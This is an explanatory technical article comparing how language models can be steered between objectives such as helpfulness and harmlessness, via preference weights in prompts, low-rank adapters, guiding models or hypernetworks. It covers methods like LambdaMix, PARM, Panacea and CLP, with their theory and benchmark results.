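LambdaMix, which Karouzos and Aletras published in November 2026, brings this design to reinforcement learning for language models. Its formula from earlier, now with the scaling factor included, is

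$$W(\mathbf{w}) = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\big(w_1B_1A_1 + w_2B_2A_2\big),$$

where $r$ is the rank of each adapter and $\alpha$ is a constant. They used $r=8$ and $\alpha=128$, so weights of (0.7, 0.3) add $11.2\,B_1A_1 + 4.8\,B_2A_2$. PaLoRA usually trains the main network along with the adapters, but LambdaMix freezes $W_0$.

LambdaMix also takes its training weights from PaLoRA's schedule instead of drawing them at random. Dimitriadis and colleagues argued that random draws make training unstable when they favour one task several times in a row or jump from one extreme to the other. Their schedule starts from a few fixed vectors, raises each weight to a power that grows during training, and rescales the results to sum to one. In LambdaMix, the power rises from 0 to 3.3. A fixed vector of (0.8, 0.2) would give (0.5, 0.5) at the start, (0.8, 0.2) after 30% of training and (0.99, 0.01) at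 the end.

Karouzos and Aletras cycle through four such vectors: the two extremes, equal weights and one random draw. By update 25 of 500, the vector (1, 0) already gives weights of about (0.96, 0.04), so for most of the run only the random vector supplies weights that are neither equal nor close to an extreme.

### One LambdaMix update

LambdaMix builds on group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that needs no extra layer to predict scores. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the program compares them with each other. LambdaMix standardizes each objective's rewards within the group, combines them using the weights, and standardizes the sums again over the whole batch:

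$$z_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad U_i = \sum_j w_j z_{i,j}, \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{U_i-\mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}.$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is the reward of response $i$ on objective $j$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and sample standard deviations. Karouzos and Aletras use eight responses per prompt and 64 per update. In the hypothetical example below, the whole batch is one group of four responses. The last two columns apply different weights to the same responses, although in a real run the model would generate separate responses for each setting.

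| Response | Helpfulness (standardized) | Harmlessness (standardized) | Advantage at (0.7, 0.3) | Advantage at (0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (1.16) | 0.2 (−1.39) | 0.83 | −1.30 |
| 2 | 6 (0.39) | 0.6 (0.46) | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 4 (−0.39) | 0.5 (0) | −0.57 | −0.24 |
| 4 | 2 (−1.16) | 0.7 (0.93) | −1.12 | 0.63 |

Response 1 is very helpful but the least harmless. With weights of (0.7, 0.3), its standardized scores combine to $0.7\times1.16 - 0.3\times1.39 = 0.40$. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation of 0.48 gives an advantage of 0.83, so the update makes the response more likely. With weights of (0.3, 0.7), the advantage is −1.30, so the update makes the response less likely.

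Without the first standardization, helpfulness would determine the order in both cases, because helpfulness scores span a range of 6 and harmlessness scores span a range of 0.5. Even with 70% of the weight on harmlessness, response 1 would have the highest weighted reward and response 4 the lowest.

The program then applies a clipped loss like PPO's, with a drift penalty. Each adapter receives the gradient scaled by its weight, so at (0.7, 0.3) the harmlessness scores also affect the helpfulness adapter's training.

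The preference weights have to control both the mixture of adapters and the reward weights used for scoring. Karouzos and Aletras trained one version of Qwen3.5-9B with varying mixtures but equal reward weights, and training pushed every mixture towards the same balance. They trained another with varying reward weights but an equal mixture. Both adapters then always receive gradients of the same strength, so neither is tied to a particular objective. The spans on helpfulness and harmlessness stayed below 0.18 in both versions, about as narrow as in the control version, where the mixture and reward weights were both fixed.

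Standardizing also changes what a weight means. If four responses had harmlessness scores between 0.50 and 0.51, LambdaMix would stretch those differences until they counted as much as the large ones in the table. With the same weights, the number of points of one reward needed to offset a point of another therefore varies from group to group, and the update doesn't maximize a fixed weighted reward. Standardizing raised hypervolume on all four models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but lowered it on both models tested on rewriting comments to hide personal details.

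### Networks that output parameters

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the parameters of another network, the target. *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2020) uses one to cover a whole Pareto front. The hypernetwork passes the preference weights through a few shared layers and has a separate output for each matrix of the target. Training again draws random preference weights and computes a weighted loss, but it updates only the hypernetwork, since the target has no parameters of its own to train.

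Navon and colleagues also tried a version that uses the weights to set a target for the results, somewhat as MOC does. The target is a point on the front where $w_1L_1 = w_2L_2$, with $L_1$ and $L_2$ as the two losses, so at weights of (0.8, 0.2) the second loss should be four times the first. Researchers still use hypernetworks for trade-offs outside language models, for example in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

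CLP is the simplest case of a hypernetwork. A single linear layer with two preference weights as inputs multiplies each weight by its own column of numbers and adds the results. If the outputs are the target's parameters, those columns are CLP's two copies. Adding hidden layers lets the parameters follow a curve instead of a straight line as the preference weights change.

Those hidden layers make it impractical to generate a whole language model. If the last hidden layer has 100 units, the output layer needs 100 numbers for every parameter of the target, or 700 billion for a model with 7 billion parameters. Navon and colleagues acknowledge that a simple hypernetwork grows in proportion to its target. They suggest either generating the target in pieces with one smaller network, given a learned label for each piece, or generating only some of the parameters. *HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong,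 2026) takes the second approach, using a hypernetwork to generate only low-rank adapters for an image generator. Its inputs are the user's request and the unfinished image, not preference weights.

An even smaller output is a scale and a shift for each number that a layer produces. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, apply this technique, feature-wise modulation, to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. If $o$ is the output of an attention block, the model continues with

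$$o' = \gamma \cdot o + \delta,$$

where the hypernetwork supplies $\gamma$ and $\delta$, and the multiplication is entry by entry. An output of (2, −1) with scales (1.5, 0) and shifts (0, 0.5) becomes (3, 0.5). Scaling an output has the same effect as scaling the rows of the matrix that produced it, so this still counts as changing parameters.

Their hypernetwork also works without stated weights. It takes a few pairs of responses, along with the user's choices between them, and summarizes these in 256 numbers. A developer could feed in preference weights instead, but Kobalczyk and colleagues wanted to serve users who can't express their preferences as weights. They trained the model with DPO on pairs where the more helpful response was the less honest one. Ordinary DPO ranked such pairs correctly only half the time, because half of the simulated users cared about helpfulness and half about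 honesty. The conditioned model became more accurate as it saw more of a user's choices. This tests how the model ranks existing responses, not what it writes. Kobalczyk and colleagues describe their use of modulation as a prototype.

### Steering a frozen model with PARM

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, leave the main language model untouched and put the preference weights into a second model that guides it. PARM is itself a language model, and the logarithm of the probability it gives each next token serves as that token's reward. The combined probability is

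$$\pi(y_t) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t)\;\pi_{\text{PARM}}(y_t \mid \mathbf{w})^{1/\beta}.$$

This is the exact solution of the penalized problem from earlier, applied one token at a time. Lin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, so the method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each token and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the main model gives 70% to a token that begins a direct answer and 30% to one that begins a refusal. If most of the preference weight is on harmlessness and PARM gives these tokens 10% and 90%, the products are 0.07 and 0.27, and the refusal's probability rises to 79%. If most of the weight is on helpfulness and PARM gives them 80% and 20%, the refusal's probability falls to 10%.

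The weights enter PARM through a small matrix in the middle of a low-rank adapter:

$$W(\mathbf{w}) = W_0 + s\,\big(B_1C_1A_1 + B_2\,C_2(\mathbf{w})\,A_2\big).$$

The term with $C_1$ is the same for all users, and $s$ is a fixed scale. The cores $C_1$ and $C_2$ are both 4 × 4 in the experiments, and a linear layer computes the 16 entries of $C_2$ from the preference weights. Generating $B_2$ and $A_2$ as well would require another 32,768 outputs for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

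Since the layer is linear and the weights sum to one, its output for two objectives always has the form

$$C_2(\mathbf{w}) = w_1M_1 + w_2M_2.$$

PARM therefore mixes matrices by weight, as CLP and LambdaMix do, but its matrices are tiny and both objectives share $B_2$ and $A_2$. Lin and colleagues point out that Panacea is a special case with diagonal cores. Each weight in Panacea scales one fixed pair of directions, while a weight in PARM can change how strongly any of four input directions affects any of four output directions.

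PARM trains much like Panacea's DPO version. Both use separate labels for each objective and apply the preference weights to the losses, but PARM's loss leaves out the starting model's probabilities. The earlier method GenARM trained a separate guiding model for each objective and combined their rewards only at inference. With Alpaca-7B as the main model, PARM's average weighted reward for helpfulness and harmlessness was 2.59, compared with 0.80 for GenARM.

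The guiding model can be much smaller than the one it guides. Lin and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter PARM to steer the 65-billion-parameter Alpaca without training it, and got an average weighted reward of 3.46, compared with 1.81 for GenARM. In one test prompt, a user asks how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. With all the weight on helpfulness, the smaller Alpaca's responses include exaggerated claims and fake identities. With equal weights, the advice is to keep claims accurate and well documented, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it is not to commit fraud.

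## Which route can represent more trade-offs?

A conditioned model can represent a trade-off only if some setting of its preference weights produces the right behaviour. Panacea adjusts a few directions in each matrix, CLP mixes whole copies of the parameters, and a prompt changes no parameters. A small change in parameters can cause a large change in behaviour, so how much of the model each route changes is not a reliable way to rank them.

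### How far the weights can move a matrix

With two objectives, $w_2 = 1 - w_1$, so every method that mixes matrices in proportion to the weights has the form

$$W(\mathbf{w}) = W_{(0,1)} + w_1 D, \qquad D = W_{(1,0)} - W_{(0,1)}.$$

Each matrix moves along a straight line as $w_1$ rises from 0 to 1. The methods differ in which directions $D$ training can produce. In Panacea, $D$ is $s\,(u_9v_9^\top - u_{10}v_{10}^\top)$, which has rank at most 2. In LambdaMix, $D$ is proportional to $B_1A_1 - B_2A_2$. Each product has rank at most $r$, so $D$ has rank at most $2r$. The table gives these limits for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, using the ranks from the published experiments.

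| Method | Path of the matrix | Highest rank of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | stays at one point | 0 |
| Panacea | line | 2 |
| PARM (in the guiding model) | line | 4 |
| LambdaMix | line | 16 |
| Full CLP | line | 4,096 |
| Hypernetwork with hidden layers | curve | depends on its outputs |

Full CLP can reproduce any of these lines by storing the two ends as its copies. LambdaMix can reproduce Panacea if each of its adapters has a rank of at least nine, which is enough to hold Panacea's eight shared terms and one objective's own term. Because the weights sum to one, the shared terms keep their full strength in every mixture. Karouzos and Aletras used a rank of eight, and at that rank neither method can reproduce everything the other can.

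A model's behaviour can be more than a blend of the two extremes even when each matrix follows a straight path between them. Suppose one layer multiplies its input $x$ by $w_1$, which rises from 0 to 1 along the path, and the next multiplies the result by $w_2$, which falls from 1 to 0. The output $w_1w_2x$ is zero at both extremes, so any blend of the two would also be zero, but at equal weights the output is $x/4$. Real networks have many more layers, so straight paths can produce a much wider range of new behaviour. A hypernetwork can also bend the path, but that helps only if the best trade-offs can't lie on a straight one.

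### Does a full core represent more than a diagonal one?

Lin and colleagues argue that PARM's full core makes it more expressive than an adapter with a diagonal core. Let $b_i$ be the columns of $B$ and $a_j^\top$ the rows of $A$. A diagonal core can scale only the $r$ products $b_ia_i^\top$, while a full core can combine all $r^2$ products $b_ia_j^\top$. They prove that these $r^2$ products are linearly independent when $A$ and $B$ have rank $r$. At $r=4$, the possible updates therefore span 16 dimensions with a full core and 4 with a diagonal core.

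The proof is correct, but it counts dimensions for fixed $A$ and $B$, and training can change both. Any core $C$ has a singular value decomposition $PSQ^\top$, which gives

$$BCA = (BP)\,S\,(Q^\top A).$$

The right-hand side is an adapter of the same rank with a diagonal core. At any single setting of the preference weights, a diagonal core with different $A$ and $B$ can represent anything a full core can.

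The full core does gain something when the same $A$ and $B$ must serve every setting. Take the core

$$C(\mathbf{w}) = w_1\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + w_2\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This core's determinant is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. A diagonal core whose entries are linear in the weights has a determinant that is a product of two linear functions, and no such product with real coefficients equals $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. So no choice of $A$ and $B$ makes this core diagonal at all weights. The gain is still smaller than the comparison of 16 dimensions with 4 suggests, because a user with two objectives can move the core along only one line. Training determines where that line lies in the 16-dimensional space.

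Lin and colleagues compared three adapters with a total rank of 8 on helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Adapter | Hypervolume | Mean weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Panacea's diagonal design | 101.8 | 1.62 |
| One 8 × 8 core that depends on the weights | 104.4 | 2.38 |
| A shared 4 × 4 core and a 4 × 4 core that depends on the weights | 113.4 | 2.59 |

The 8 × 8 core can represent everything that the other two can, because it can keep any entry constant by giving it the same value for both objectives. It still came second, so the result must depend on how easily training finds a good solution as well as on the range of models each can represent.

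### How one set of parameters can hold several behaviours

A prompt adds no rank to any matrix, but it changes the numbers that flow through the network. Language models contain units that compute $\max(0, z)$ or a smooth version of it, and such a unit can work as a switch. Suppose a model should output a quantity $p$ when only helpfulness counts and another quantity $q$ when only harmlessness counts, both between 0 and 10. If earlier layers have converted the text of the prompt into the number $w_1$, a fixed network can compute

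$$\max\big(0,\; p - 10(1-w_1)\big) + \max\big(0,\; q - 10w_1\big).$$

With $p=6$ and $q=9$, the output is 6 at $w_1=1$, 9 at $w_1=0$ and 5 at $w_1=0.5$. The parameters stay the same, and the output at equal weights isn't the average of the other two.

A prompt-conditioned model needs enough capacity to store the computations for both $p$ and $q$ in the same parameters, while full CLP can put them in separate copies of the parameters. The example shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

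### Theorems that assume enough capacity

The proof by Zhong and colleagues that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front rests on two assumptions:

- For every weight vector, the adapted model can reach the maximum of the combined objective.
- At a given weight vector, the possible models include every probability distribution over responses.

For the weighted sum, the proof takes two models and builds a third that behaves like the first with probability $p$ and like the second otherwise. The assumption about distributions guarantees that a language model can represent this mixture. The mixture's scores lie on the straight line between those of the two original models, so the set of achievable scores is convex. Every point on the front of a convex set is the best point for some weighted sum. Training that reaches the best model at every weight should therefore find the whole front.

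When there is a drift penalty, one step of the proof needs a small correction because it treats the mixture's penalty as the average of the two models' penalties, when it is usually lower. In the toy problem with answers A (1, 0), B (0, 1) and C (0.75, 0.75), suppose the starting model gives all three equal probability. A model that always gives A, or always gives B, has a KL divergence of 1.10 from the starting model, while a model that gives each half the time has a divergence of 0.41. The mixture therefore does better than the proof requires, so the conclusion still holds.

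"Entire" is also too strong when there is no drift penalty. Mixtures of B and C lie on the front, but they are optimal only at $w_1=0.25$, where B and C do equally well. A model could therefore give an optimal answer at every weight without ever producing them. The drift penalty removes such ties.

Zhong and colleagues describe both assumptions as easy to satisfy, but the one about distributions is very strong if read literally. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion two-token responses to a single prompt, and each needs its own probability. A rank-8 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has only about 20 million parameters. However, the proof uses the assumption only to form mixtures, which is much less demanding.

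To compare the routes, we need to know whether two pairs of directions per matrix are enough to cover the front. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it assumes that the model can reach every maximum. Zhong and colleagues offer some support for that assumption from a preliminary experiment, in which a rank-4 adapter of the same form did about as well as fine-tuning all of Alpaca-7B's parameters. The experiment shows that a low rank can be enough for ordinary fine-tuning, but it doesn't test whether a rank-2 change can move a model from one extreme trade-off to the other.

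The rest of the proof doesn't depend on singular values, so it also shows that a prompt-conditioned model recovers the front if it can reach the maximum at every weight and represent the same mixtures. The theorem therefore gives no reason to rank Panacea above a prompt or CLP.

Lee and colleagues state a more flexible version of the capacity assumption in their analysis of MAESTRO. Let $V^*(\mathbf{w})$ be the highest weighted reward that the model could reach if it had to serve only the weights $\mathbf{w}$. They assume that a single set of parameters $\theta^*$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of this at every weight:

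$$J_{\mathbf{w}}(\theta^*) \ge V^*(\mathbf{w}) - \varepsilon.$$

Such a model is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible solution to MAESTRO's worst-case objective. When $\varepsilon=0$, the condition is Panacea's assumption that the model can reach every maximum. Neither paper proves that its design meets the condition.

The advantage of $\varepsilon$ is that researchers can estimate it. If a separately trained model beats the conditioned one by 0.1 at some weight, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.1. Lee and colleagues found MAESTRO's fronts comparable to those of separately trained models, and take this as a sign that putting the weights in the prompt sacrifices little performance. This is encouraging for the prompt route, but it is weak evidence that $\varepsilon$ is small, because separately trained models often also fall short of the best achievable reward.

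Part of $\varepsilon$ comes from the drift penalty and would remain even with unlimited capacity. In the toy problem with $\beta=0.1$, the penalized optimum loses at most about 0.04 of weighted reward at any weight. With $\beta=1$, it loses 0.26 at the extremes.

### Why a straight line can be enough

With a drift penalty, the ideal behaviour follows a straight line in the logits. Taking the logarithm of the exact solution to the penalized problem gives

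$$\log \pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}(y) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{w_1r_1(y) + w_2r_2(y)}{\beta} - \log Z_{\mathbf{w}}.$$

The weights sum to one, so $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ equals $w_1\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + w_2\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Grouping the terms by weight then gives

$$\log \pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}(y) = w_1\log\pi^*_1(y) + w_2\log\pi^*_2(y) + \text{constant},$$

where $\pi^*_1$ and $\pi^*_2$ are the ideal models for the separate objectives. The constant doesn't depend on the response, so it affects only the scaling that makes the probabilities sum to one. Equivalently, one can raise each model's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiply them, and rescale.

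In the toy problem with $\beta=0.1$, the ideal logits are (10, 0, 7.5) for the first objective and (0, 10, 7.5) for the second. Each model gives C a probability of 7.6%. Averaging the logits with equal weights gives (5, 5, 7.5), which raises the probability of C to 86%. Mixing can therefore favor an answer that both models rarely give, as long as it is a clear second choice in both.

This result weakens the case for curved paths, but it doesn't show that the parameters should also follow a line. Logits depend nonlinearly on the parameters of every layer except the last, and the version of CLP that changes only the last layer steered poorly even though it fits the theory exactly. The result also concerns the probabilities of whole responses. A program that averages logits one token at a time rescales at every token by an amount that depends on the text so far, so it doesn't exactly reproduce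 the ideal model.

Without a drift penalty, mixing separately trained models fails on the toy problem, which Wang and colleagues use as a counterexample. One ideal model always answers A and the other always answers B, so neither assigns any probability to its second choice, C. At equal weights, the multiplication rule gives all three answers a probability of zero, so the mixture is undefined.

Their error bound shows how quickly the guarantee weakens between these two cases. If each separate model is within $\varepsilon$ of its own optimum, the mixture's loss is at most $\varepsilon$ times a multiplier. One term of the multiplier is

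$$\frac{4 \times \text{number of possible answers}}{\text{smallest probability that either model gives any answer}}.$$

With three answers and $\beta=1$, the smallest probability is 0.17 and the term is 70. With $\beta=0.1$, the smallest probability is 0.00004 and the term is about 286,000. If the separate models had an error of 0.001, the bound would then allow a loss of 286, even though no reward in this problem exceeds 1. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about the effect of training errors here, though this doesn't show that the mixture is bad.

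### Limits of prompts for frozen models

Several papers prove that prompts can't do everything that changing the parameters can. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) studied ordinary prompts, "soft" prompts made of trained vectors instead of words, and prefix-tuning, which puts trained vectors in front of the input at every layer.

Their main argument concerns the weighted averages that attention takes over tokens. If a prefix takes a share $\alpha$ of a token's attention, the layer's output becomes

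$$o' = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,v,$$

where $o$ is the output without the prefix and $v$ is the average contribution of the prefix. Suppose a token gave 60% of its attention to one word of the user's question and 40% to another. If the prefix takes half the attention, those shares become 30% and 20%, but their ratio is still three to two. The prefix can't make the layer attend to the words in different proportions. Fine-tuning the attention matrices can, and Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning.

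*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) qualifies this in practice with experiments in which prefixes changed the attention patterns of language models considerably, although the models still performed badly. The change grew with the length of the prefix. This is compatible with the formula, because a longer prefix can take a larger share of the attention, and the changed output of one layer is the input of the next. The effect of length also suggests that a preference prompt consisting of a short sentence with percentages could receive little attention in a long conversation unless the model is trained to attend to it.

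*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives an even smaller case, a dataset of two examples for a fixed one-layer transformer. The examples share a token but need different outputs for it, and the paper proves that no soft prompt can make the model reproduce both. The frozen layer ties the two outputs together, and adding trainable parameters to the prompt can't separate them.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove limits on how well a single prompt of ordinary text can make a fixed transformer answer every question in a set correctly. Prompts much shorter than the task rarely help a model that would otherwise fail. With very long prompts, the model tends to give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and end in the same token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the length of the task avoid both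 problems. For some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers through prompts of reasonable length.

Short prompts can't be enough for arbitrary tasks because there are too few of them. A thousand yes-or-no questions have $2^{1000}$ possible sets of answers, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows only about $2^{150}$ different ten-token prompts, so most sets of answers have no corresponding prompt.

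These limits need not apply to MO-ODPO, MOC or MAESTRO, because those methods train the parameters with the weights already in the prompt. Lee and colleagues trained a rank-64 adapter for MAESTRO. In the switch example, no prompt could make a frozen model output $q$ if it had never learned to compute it. Training can add that computation and teach the model when to use it, so the prompt only has to select a behaviour. Weighting two objectives in whole percentages requires 101 settings, far fewer than $2^{1000}$, and the developer knows during training what each setting should mean.

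Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give a similar explanation in terms of probability. They treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor that has learned a distribution over tasks, and a prompt as evidence about the current task. Prompting works well for tasks this distribution covers suitably, but some others require changing the parameters. Training on many weight vectors puts the requested trade-offs into the distribution. What a prompt can do depends heavily on the model's parameters. Yu and colleagues also cite results in which researchers design a transformer so that prompts can make it approximate a wide class of functions.

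None of this proves that a prompt-conditioned model can represent as many trade-offs as a parameter-conditioned model of the same size. A trained model has limited capacity, and no theorem in these papers compares the two routes at equal size.

### What a weighted sum misses

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the limit of weighted sums geometrically. With two objectives, all points with the same weighted reward lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximizing the weighted reward pushes this line outward until it last touches the set of achievable scores. If the front has a dent, the line touches the edges of the dent, and no choice of weights lets it reach the points inside.

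This limit comes from the training objective, so it applies equally whether the preference weights enter through a prompt, singular values or a hypernetwork. Even a hypernetwork that can represent any trade-off curve will be trained away from points inside a dent in the curve. Developers could also use the Tchebycheff function with a prompt, or give target rewards to a hypernetwork.

Researchers disagree on whether a language model's trade-off front can have dents, where it curves inward. Zhong and colleagues' proof rules dents out, because mixtures of models fill them in. Lu and colleagues argue that the relation between a model's parameters and its scores is too nonlinear for mixtures to do this. The two claims concern different sets, since the scores of all possible distributions form a convex set, but the scores that one architecture can reach with its parameters may not.

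Language models can often produce mixtures easily, since a random choice of first token can determine whether the model answers directly or refuses. A model can also be more helpful on some prompts and more harmless on others, which smooths the front when scores are averaged over many prompts. But these mixtures fill gaps in the front only on average, so a user who wants every answer to be moderately helpful and moderately harmless may still get some answers at each extreme.

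Lu and colleagues try to reach more of the Pareto front by adjusting rewards during training. When the user states weights, their method multiplies the weighted reward by a number between 0.5 and 2, which is higher after a checkpoint expands the front. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly. With GRPO and half the weight on accuracy, mean accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and mean length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. With more weight on conciseness and clarity, accuracy barely changed and length grew from 650 to 731 tokens.

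These gains can't come from removing the geometric limit. The method multiplies every weighted reward by the same positive number, which leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so it still favours the same points on the front. It can change only how strongly each training step moves the model. Lu and colleagues also have a version that changes the weights themselves, but it is for users who have no stated preferences. In both versions the front consists of checkpoints from training, so neither gives a user a single model to steer.

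Weighted sums have a smaller problem when a weight is zero. Suppose the toy problem also had an answer with rewards (1, 0.5). It is better than A, but both have a weighted reward of 1 at weights of (1, 0), so training at those weights doesn't favor it over A. At (0.99, 0.01), it has a higher weighted reward than A. Lee and colleagues therefore guarantee full Pareto optimality only when every weight is positive. A developer can avoid the tie by giving every objective at least a small weight.

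## Which route follows the weights better in direct comparisons?

Three studies have trained both prompt-conditioned and parameter-conditioned models on the same tasks, and their results seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues at Google found in 2024 that CLP, which averages jointly trained copies of the parameters, responded more strongly to the weights than a model with the weights in its prompt. Karouzos and Aletras found the same for LambdaMix in November 2026. But in October 2026, Lee and colleagues reported that MAESTRO, which puts the weights in the prompt, clearly beat Panacea, which puts them in the model's parameters as singular values.

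### Summaries with T5 models in 2024

Wang and colleagues trained CLP and a prompt-conditioned model with the same objective and for the same number of steps. The models summarized news articles, and three rewards scored the summaries for overlap with a human-written summary, factual consistency and general quality. The consistency reward conflicts with the other two because it favours short summaries and they favour longer ones. The prompt began with each objective's name followed by its weight, written five times, as in "factuality: 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4". Repeating the number helped the model use it, although more repetitions weren't always better.

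With a 220-million-parameter T5 model trained for 30,000 steps, both routes mostly dominated rewarded soups, so prompting did well on quality. But its results clustered on a small part of the Pareto front, while those of the full and attention versions of CLP were evenly spread. For an article about Dave Cash, the prompted model wrote the same sentence whether most of the weight was on consistency or overlap, and it got his first name wrong both times.

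The version of CLP that copies only the final layer also collapsed to a small region of results when tested with a 3-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts. The full and attention versions still mostly dominated the prompted model and the soups. Putting the preference weights in the parameters therefore isn't enough if they can affect only the last step of the computation.

The prompted model also learned more slowly. The full and attention versions of CLP were steerable after 10,000 steps, whereas the prompted model needed about 60,000, and even then its results covered a much narrower range. The prompted results for consistency and quality collapsed to a single point on a 60-million-parameter model but spread out much better on a 770-million-parameter model. Wang and colleagues still describe prompting as unpredictable across model sizes and pairs of rewards, while CLP behaved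 consistently.

Prompting was also more sensitive to how preference weights were sampled in training. CLP gave similar results with Dirichlet concentrations of 0.3 and 1.0, but the prompted model did not. In the experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model, lower concentrations tended to make the methods more steerable, sometimes with a slightly worse front. Wang and colleagues call a concentration of 0.3 "narrow", which is misleading because it favours weights near the extremes. They found that sampling close to one central point instead makes a model more likely to ignore the weights.

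To check that these differences appeared in the text as well as in the rewards, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Ultra judge summaries of 2,000 articles. It compared two methods on conciseness when both put 80% of the weight on consistency, and on quality when both put 80% of the weight on quality. A method won an article if it won one comparison and at least tied the other. Full CLP's win rate was 11.6 percentage points higher than prompting's, and the attention version's was 16.5 points higher than prompting's. The test used the 770-million-parameter models, the size at which prompting's results had spread out best.

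The leads over rewarded soups were smaller than those over the prompted model, at 4.9 and 9.5 points, even though the prompted model had a better front. The judge's comparisons depend on steerability as well as quality, so the smaller leads suggest that the soups followed the weights better.

### LambdaMix on helpfulness and harmlessness

Karouzos and Aletras tested newer and larger models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They trained LambdaMix and a prompted model with the same form of reinforcement learning, for 500 updates of 64 responses each. After the user's message, the prompted model received a line that began "Priorities for this response" and gave each objective's name and weight. They also reimplemented Panacea and MOC in the same setup.

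The first task used 1,354 test questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset for training models to be helpful without being harmful. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.8735, compared with 0.7760 for prompting, the best baseline. The difference in control was much larger, with LambdaMix having a helpfulness span of 1.931, compared with 0.300 for prompting, and a harmlessness span of 1.982, compared with 0.379.

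The table gives the hypervolume on each model, with reversals in brackets. Eleven weight settings give ten steps for each objective, so there are 20 chances for a reversal.

| Model | LambdaMix | Prompt | Panacea | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 (0) | 0.440 (10) | 0.373 (10) | 0.367 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.791 (3) | 0.747 (9) | 0.633 (11) | 0.620 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.874 (1) | 0.776 (5) | 0.691 (10) | 0.685 |
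| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.855 (1) | 0.796 (6) | 0.707 (7) | 0.697 |

If the scores went up and down at random, about ten of the twenty steps would be reversals. By that standard, Panacea showed almost no control on three of the four models, and prompting showed almost none on Olmo 3 7B or Qwen3-4B. The two larger models did follow the weights when prompted, but weakly and with several reversals.

LambdaMix gave better answers as well as a wider choice of them. On the two larger models, at least one of its settings beat every setting of every baseline on both objectives. At equal weights on Qwen3.5-9B, it averaged 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, compared with 5.38 and 8.16 for prompting.

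MOC, the other method that puts weights in the prompt, did worse than plain prompting on all four models. On Qwen3-4B, it had the widest helpfulness span of the conditioned baselines, at 0.577, but its hypervolume of 0.527 was below the untrained model's. MOC's matching penalty can lower a reward that exceeds the requested weight, which could explain why it gave some control but poor quality. He et al., who developed MOC, had not compared it with a single model conditioned on the weights through its parameters.

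Only *HoE* beat LambdaMix on this task, and only on Olmo 3 7B. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) introduced the method, which starts from adapters trained separately for each objective, merges them to make further adapters for intermediate trade-offs, and trains small routers to choose between them. Karouzos and Aletras's version had a hypervolume of 0.784 and a helpfulness span of 6.11, compared with 0.763 and 3.74 for LambdaMix, but it used three times as many training responses. HoE also applies the preference weights through the parameters, so this exception doesn't favour prompting.

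These figures are averages over many questions, and single answers can be less regular. For example, a user asked LambdaMix on Qwen3.5-9B about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined to answer. At equal weights it explained how sellers create false urgency, and with all the weight on helpfulness it explained misleading "original" prices. The helpfulness scores rose from 4.7 to 5.7 to 8.0, as they should. The harmlessness scores should have fallen at each step, but they dropped from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8.

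### Maths problems and rewritten comments

The second task combined maths problems from GSM8K with two formatting rules per problem, such as using at most 40 words or no commas. The two objectives were answering correctly and following the rules. On Qwen3.6-27B, moving LambdaMix's weight from the rules to correctness raised accuracy from 47.0% to 95.3% and lowered compliance from 97.8% to 74.5%, with no reversals. The prompted model's accuracy changed by only 7.3 points on Qwen3.6-27B and by 2.7 points on Qwen3.5-9B, or eight of the 300 test problems. On Olmo 3 7B, HoE again had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix (0.558 versus 0.529).

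In the third task, models rewrote online comments to hide personal details, such as the writer's age, while keeping as much of the wording as possible. Karouzos and Aletras ran it on the two largest models. On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights in the prompt produced a net change in the privacy verdict on only one of the 111 comments, compared with eight for LambdaMix. A version of LambdaMix that doesn't standardize each objective's rewards had the best hypervolume, 0.438. The standard version scored 0.386, below Panacea's 0.395.

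Panacea also had a higher hypervolume than prompting in the rewriting task on both models and in the maths task on Qwen3-4B (0.542 against 0.534). These leads don't show better control. In the maths case, its spans were about 0.02 on both objectives, smaller than the prompted model's.

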